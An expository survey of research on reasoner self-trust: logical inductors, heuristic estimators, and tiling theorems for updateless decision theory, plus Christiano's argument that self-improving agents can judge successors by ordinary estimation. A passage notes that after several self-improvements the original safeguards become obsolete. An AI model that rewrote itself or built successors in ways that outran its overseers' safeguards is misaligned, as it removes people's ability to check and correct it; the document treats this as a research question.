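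The first rule also seems to go wrong about liar-like statements. Let A be "Q's price for A on day m will be below 0.5", and suppose L prices A at 0.5001. Given that L will be the list for day m, A is false, but the rule sets P's credence in A at 0.5001. P can defer exactly and still be coherent in the required sense only because its large credences have to respect just propositional logic, and showing that L makes A false takes arithmetic.

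### Treating the existence of an argument as evidence

A logical inductor learns to rely on whatever has worked, without needing to know why it works. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, looked for a reasoner that forms its credences by weighing arguments. Their main example is estimating how many primes x up to N have x + 2 prime as well. A number near N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If one knows nothing about how the primality of x and of x + 2 are related, one can presume independence and estimate N/(ln N)² such pairs. Taking into account that x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, along with similar facts, raises the estimate by about 30%.

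Such estimates are *defeasible*, meaning a further argument can overturn them. The same presumption gives the same estimate for pairs x and x + 1, until one notices that one of the two must be even.

A *heuristic estimator* is a program that estimates a statement's probability from a set of arguments. A proof checker, by contrast, gives no estimate until it receives a valid proof. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, including that it should respect proofs and that repeating an argument should not change its estimate.

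They also suggest how such an estimator might trust itself. Suppose someone shows it an argument that there is a second argument that would make it confident of A. A self-trusting estimator would become more confident of A without seeing the second argument.

Löb's theorem does not seem to forbid this, because its proof needs "if A is provable, then A" as a fixed premise. The estimator treats the existence of a convincing argument for A as a reason to believe A that other reasons can outweigh, so it need not give high probability to "if there is a convincing argument for A, then A".

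Christiano and colleagues describe how this might support the consistency of ZFC, the standard theory of sets. ZFC proves that any finite set of its axioms is consistent, and it also proves that it can do this for every finite set. The consistency proofs of Artemov and Grobner stop at the corresponding point because the next step requires soundness. A self-trusting estimator could go further and conclude that each finite set is almost surely consistent, and therefore that ZFC almost surely is. It would withdraw this conclusion if someone later derived a contradiction from ZFC.

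The more easily the estimator accepts arguments for falsehoods, the less the existence of an argument should count. Christiano and colleagues mention an estimator that always sides with the longest argument it has seen. Such an estimator could find support for anything, so learning that support exists should not change its estimates. They allow a good estimator to be uncertain about how easily it accepts arguments for falsehoods. In one of their examples, the estimator never becomes fully confident of a true self-referential statement. Its remaining doubt equals the probability it gives to being *unsound*, meaning that arguments could permanently drive its estimate for some true statement down to 0.

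In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. They called their discussion of consistency speculative and thought that properly investigating a rule for self-trust would require a much clearer idea of how an estimator would work.

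## Agents that would keep their own reasoning, 2013 to 2026

A reasoner may trust her later credences without ever having to act on that trust. But suppose she can change how her later self will choose. The woman who expects to take LSQ, and so to believe that she can fly, would want a friend to lock the balcony door tonight. The forecaster who plans to read her barometer before deciding about a picnic would refuse to settle the decision now, because she expects to choose better after reading it. A reasoner can therefore ask whether she would replace her way of reasoning if she had the chance, instead of asking whether her beliefs are reliable.

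Demski and colleagues define trust as not preferring to modify another agent when given the opportunity. The two may be the same agent at different times. Trust depends on which modifications are available. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent's earlier stages trust its later stages even when they could remove those properties. A property rarely tiles on its own. For example, if an agent is honest because it reasons that liars get caught, it will stay honest only as long as it keeps reasoning that way.

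Some decision theories would lead an agent to rewrite its own reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if he expects the agent to leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes once the predictor has filled them, but before he makes his prediction, it recommends becoming an agent who takes only the closed box.

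An agent that could work out all its later choices in advance would find the test easy, but it would gain nothing by thinking further when the time came. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore proposed the *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. It requires a tiling result to allow for a trusting agent that cannot predict what the trusted agent will do. A chess player can rely on a stronger partner's next move without knowing it in advance, because she knows how well her partner plays.

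### Earlier attempts

An early result concerned an agent that knows how its payoff depends on its actions and always takes the action a logical inductor currently rates highest. In the long run, this agent does not expect to gain by handing control to another program for a fixed number of steps and then taking it back. But the other program must choose its actions without looking at its surroundings or at the inductor's prices, so the result covers only programs much simpler than the agent.

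The proof also assumes that the agent values "I act" as highly as the specific action it will take, even after another program has been in control for a while. This assumption fails in some environments. Suppose a machine simulates the agent and pays $1 for pressing whichever of two buttons the agent would not press. The agent expects to earn nothing from "I press a button". But it thinks it is equally likely to press either one, so it expects to earn 50 cents from each button considered separately. It would therefore prefer to let something the machine is not simulating make the choice.

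Trust over ten steps also does not extend to any number of steps, because even slight doubts about each step add up. Similarly, a swimmer may believe that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, but stay on the beach because she doubts that she would keep going.

A post from 2018, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, avoids long sequences by looking one step ahead. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the program that will act next. If four assumptions hold at every step, an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors that do so too:

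- *Abstract and concrete values agree.* The agent must value "I take an action" exactly as much as the action it will take. A causal agent playing matching pennies against a perfect predictor violates this, because it expects to win half the time with heads and half the time with tails, but never to win by playing.
- *The environment is fair.* Learning that this agent chose an action must not be bad news about the action. A predictor that punishes whatever a utility maximiser picks violates this.
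- *The agent can copy its rivals.* It must be able to calculate each rival's next move. Suppose there is a prize for performing a dance that the agent only half remembers. If a rival program knows the steps and the agent can't work out what the rival would do next, the agent has a reason to become the rival. If it can work this out, it only has to copy the move.
- *The agent trusts its later estimates, given what it will have learned by then.* The post concedes that this is false in general, and relies on a special case in which the agent will be certain of the relevant fact by the time it makes the later estimate.

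A commenter doubted the last assumption. The post's author replied that it was needed only for facts settled by the day in question, but later became less confident of it. The proof also needs exact equalities, which logical inductors reach only in the limit. The proof fails if the agent sometimes tries actions at random, but without these random trials, its estimates for actions it never takes can become meaningless.

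### Choosing without updating

Demski and colleagues proved their theorems for *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent judges its choices by its original prior, even after making observations. In a standard example, someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid the $10 on heads.

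An agent that conditions on seeing heads will refuse, because paying can now only lose it money. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. The updateless agent therefore pays, while the other agent would want to rewrite itself before the toss to pay. This made UDT a natural candidate for tiling, but in August 2024 Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that he still knew of no tiling theorem for it.

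The theory has two versions:

- *UDT 1.1* chooses a whole policy, meaning a response to every possible observation. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior.
- *UDT 1.0* chooses one response at a time. On observing o, it takes the action a for which its prior expected utility, given "I respond to o with a", is highest.

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If a UDT 1.0 agent is 80% confident that it presses red the other time, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red both times and earns $5, while a UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and earns $10.

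### Two short theorems

Every tiling theorem needs some assumption of fairness, because no agent would keep its reasoning in a world that punished it for doing so. It is fair to punish agents for walking east, which they can avoid, but not for the programming language they are written in. Demski and colleagues make this precise by defining an agent's *effective policy* as what it outwardly does once all its self-modifications have taken effect. *Policy Fairness* is the assumption that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

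Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification (Theorem 1). For any such policy, another produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification, and Policy Fairness makes the two equally good. However, the agent chooses all its responses in a single calculation, so it hardly has to trust itself, and the result does not demonstrate the kind of trust the Vingean principle requires.

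Theorem 2 covers UDT 1.0 but adds an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each of that policy's actions, judged separately, must look at least as good as the action the agent actually takes. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Its effective policy is as good overall as its actual one, so the corresponding action in the effective policy must look at least as good as the self-modifying one. That corresponding action involves no self-modification, which contradicts the strict preference.

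The agent with the buttons violates Policy Coordination because pressing green both times is better than pressing red both times, but each time, pressing green looks worse than pressing red. It would rewire itself to press green the other time. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with Theorem 2 because it assumes, without justification, that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

### The third theorem, line by line

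Theorem 3 tries to base the agent's trust on what it knows about how it makes decisions. Suppose an agent acts today and will pull either a left or a right lever tomorrow. Today it can also rewire itself to pull a particular lever. Let V(a) be its prior expected utility given that it does a today, and V(a, b) its prior expected utility given that it does a today and b tomorrow. There are five assumptions:

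- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each self-modifying action fixes exactly one other response, which is not itself a self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Rewiring oneself to do b is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire oneself and then doing b anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* An argmax is the option with the highest value. Suppose tomorrow's action will be whichever one belongs to the most valuable pair of actions. On that supposition, the best action today must be worth at least as much as the most valuable pair.
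- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the best action for tomorrow, considered separately, is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that tomorrow it will take whichever action UDT 1.0 recommends, though it may not know which action that is.

The theorem is that UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. To prove this, let r be rewiring oneself to do b₀ tomorrow, and let s be only pretending to do so.

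1. V(r) = V(s, b₀), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. V(s, b₀) is at most the highest value of V(a, b₀) for any a that is not self-modifying, because s is one of those actions.
3. That value is at most the value of the best pair (a, b), because b₀ is one of the possible actions for tomorrow.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best action today combined with "tomorrow I do whatever belongs to the best pair".
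5. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace "whatever belongs to the best pair" with "whatever is best by itself" without changing the value.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will do whatever is best by itself. Supposing this adds nothing, so the value is simply that of the best non-self-modifying action today.

So r is worth no more than that action. Demski and colleagues regard this proof, unlike the first two, as Vingean because the agent never has to predict which lever it will pull.

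A variant in the appendix assumes that learning one response never changes which other response is best. Its conclusion is that rewiring oneself is no better than pretending to do so.

### How much can an agent value an unknown choice?

Most of the work happens in the fourth line. Suppose nothing the agent does today affects the payoffs, so only tomorrow's lever matters:

| What the agent knows | Value of left | Value of right | Credence that it will pull left | Value of "whatever I choose" |
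|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has compared the levers | $70 | $40 | 1 | $70 |
| It has not yet compared them | $70 | $40 | 0.8 | $64 |
| It cannot say which it will pull | $70 | $70 | 0.5 | $70 |

In the first row, the agent knows that it will pull left, so Faith in Joint Argmax holds. In the second row, its prior assigns the same values as in the first row, but it has not yet worked out which is higher and is 80% confident that it will be left. "Whatever I choose" is then worth 0.8 × $70 + 0.2 × $40 = $64, which is $6 less than the best lever, so Faith in Joint Argmax fails. Rewiring itself to pull left is worth $70, so the agent would pay up to $6 to do it. The rewiring would change nothing, because the agent's own estimates already favour left and would lead it to pull left anyway.

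Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle, because even if the agent doesn't know its future action, it must either value that action as accurately as if it did or overvalue it.

The rules of probability make the requirement stricter still. If the agent satisfies the other assumptions, the value of "whatever I choose" is an average of the values of its possible choices, weighted by its credence in making each one. This average equals the highest value only if every choice with positive credence has that value. To meet the requirement in this simple setting, a coherent agent must therefore be certain that it will make a choice it values as highly as any other. It can be unsure which choice that is only if its prior gives several choices the same highest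 value, as in the third row.

This makes the assumption nearly the same as the conclusion. Suppose the agent can combine any ordinary action today with a rewiring that fixes any action tomorrow. Given the other assumptions, saying that no rewiring beats leaving the later choice open then amounts to saying that leaving it open is worth as much as the best pair of actions, which is Faith in Joint Argmax. The theorem is still useful because it shows exactly what an agent must believe to be content with its later choices, but it gives the agent no reason to believe it.

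An agent that has not finished its calculations may average its estimates incorrectly, so it might escape this dilemma. Demski and colleagues hope to prove a more realistic theorem for such agents by adding conditions to logical induction, such as requiring the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values. Their present proof also requires a prior that can estimate its own estimates, and for this they suggest the self-describing function of 2013, which no program can compute.

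### Allowing for error

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned note on a personal website, extends Theorem 3 to agents whose faith is slightly misplaced. It cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it is at least that recent. If the value of the unknown choice falls short of the best pair's value by at most ε, the fourth line of the proof gains an extra ε, which the later lines do not increase. No self-modification can then look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. For the agent in the second row of the table, ε is $6, exactly the amount it would pay to rewire itself.

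The note then considers whether ε might shrink with experience. It uses the theory in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which drops the usual assumption that an agent can perform every relevant calculation. The agent faces a long series of decisions and considers hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it until its record shows that the rewards fall short of its promises. When the rewards of each pair of actions average out to a fixed value, the agent's average shortfall from the best pair tends to 0.

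An average can tend to 0 even though large errors keep recurring. If an agent would pay $6 to rewire itself on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and nothing on other days, the average amount it would pay per day tends to 0, but the temptation keeps returning. If the rewiring is permanent, the agent loses its original reasoning the first time it gives in.

An agent also cannot learn the value of combinations it never tries. The note's strongest theorem therefore requires the agent to try every combination infinitely often, though ever more rarely. That might suit a gambler choosing among slot machines whose odds never change, but it does not help with a decision that comes only once. The theorem also assumes that the agent's estimates come to match the rewards it receives. An agent that meets these conditions will lose its average desire to rewire itself, but it would need a reason from outside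 the theorem to believe that it meets them.

Demski has been relaxing a different assumption. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), he describes a sequel, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The first paper treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions whose effects are known with certainty. In the sequel, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its reasoning. This is closer to ordinary life, where someone who works through the night to finish a task may impair her judgment the next day without meaning to.

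### From proofs to expected values

Demski has lost interest in the older approach to tiling, which was to look for ways around Löb's theorem. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough without the suspicious-looking devices that approach needed. He also thinks expected value describes how agents act better than a search for proofs does. He would rather prove that the system as a whole has certain properties, and that those properties tile, than prove that every action an agent takes will be safe, which was the older approach's goal. He would then examine what happens if the assumptions are slightly wrong.

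The calculation with ε supports the last of these reasons. A small failure of faith produces an equally small preference for self-modification, whereas a theory that proves its own soundness schema is inconsistent. But the older approach aimed at a stronger kind of trust. A parent agent that completed the deductive argument would know that its child's beliefs were true, while an agent covered by Theorem 3 knows only that it expects to gain nothing by interfering.

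### Learning to trust oneself from experience

Christiano doubts that an agent needs a special theory to decide whether to keep or replace itself. In his essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates every quantity as well as we do. When it considers building a successor, it has to estimate how well things would go if the successor existed. This is a quantity like any other, so an agent that estimates well will not predictably get it wrong.

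On this view, an agent should treat its own judgment much as it treats that of wise peers, as evidence, which other evidence can outweigh. Christiano applies this even to the liar-like sentence G, "my credence in G is below one half". An agent that learns its credence in G is 49% should change its mind and believe G. He adds that people trust themselves because they have observed how reliable they are, not because of an axiom.

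Christiano also answers the worry that led Yudkowsky and Herreshoff to look for proofs, which was that small risks build up over a vast number of rewrites. He thinks it is more realistic to consider tens of changes than billions. Ten successive improvements of 30% multiply a system's efficiency by more than 13, and by then it is so much better at designing successors that the original safeguards are obsolete. An agent could also combine many small changes into one batch, test it, and let the old version watch the new one at work.

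He also considers the worry that an agent might reject a sound way of reasoning because its designers left it out, and then build successors that reject it too. He replies that an effective reasoner will provisionally accept whatever patterns of reasoning lead to correct predictions, and will rediscover a pattern if it is useful enough.

These arguments work well for an agent whose estimates are already good, but an agent has to use its prior to learn from its record. Suppose two agents know that a proposed successor has made 90 correct forecasts out of 100 and that their present method has made 60 out of 100. Both treat the decision whether to adopt the successor as ordinary estimation. The first agent uses Laplace's rule, by which the successor's next forecast has a 91/102 chance, or about 89%, of being correct, and the present method's has a chance of about 60%, so it adopts the successor.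 The second uses the reversed rule, by which the chances are about 11% and 40%, so it keeps its present method.

Christiano could fairly say that the second agent is not an effective reasoner, but an agent's effectiveness depends on how well its prior suits the world, which is what the agent was trying to find out. He concedes that it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or exactly what it then knows. The objection is less of a problem for his practical conclusion, that people who can build a good reasoner need not solve self-trust separately. They can test its forecasts and judge the results by their own standards, which the reasoner might not share.

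Demski's approach depends on the prior at least as heavily. In *Coherent Care* (2026), he points out that UDT does not recommend the same choices to everyone who faces a given problem, because its recommendations depend on a prior that someone has to supply. He calls this "a real cost of UDT". *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an entry he edited in May 2026, says UDT "in some senses, does not learn".

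An updateless agent can respond to evidence if its prior favors doing so. Demski and colleagues change the coin example by giving the coin an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and letting the agent see some practice tosses first. In one version, the predictor bases the $100 payment on what the agent would have done after those same practice tosses. The agent should then pay the $10 only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight tosses, Laplace's rule gives 9/10, so paying is worth $1 on average and the agent pays. After ten heads in ten, it gives 11/12, so paying would lose about 83 cents on average and the agent refuses. If its prior followed the reversed rule instead, the agent would put the chance of heads after ten heads at 1/12. It would expect to gain about $91 by paying, and by Theorem 1 it would see no advantage in rewriting itself to refuse.
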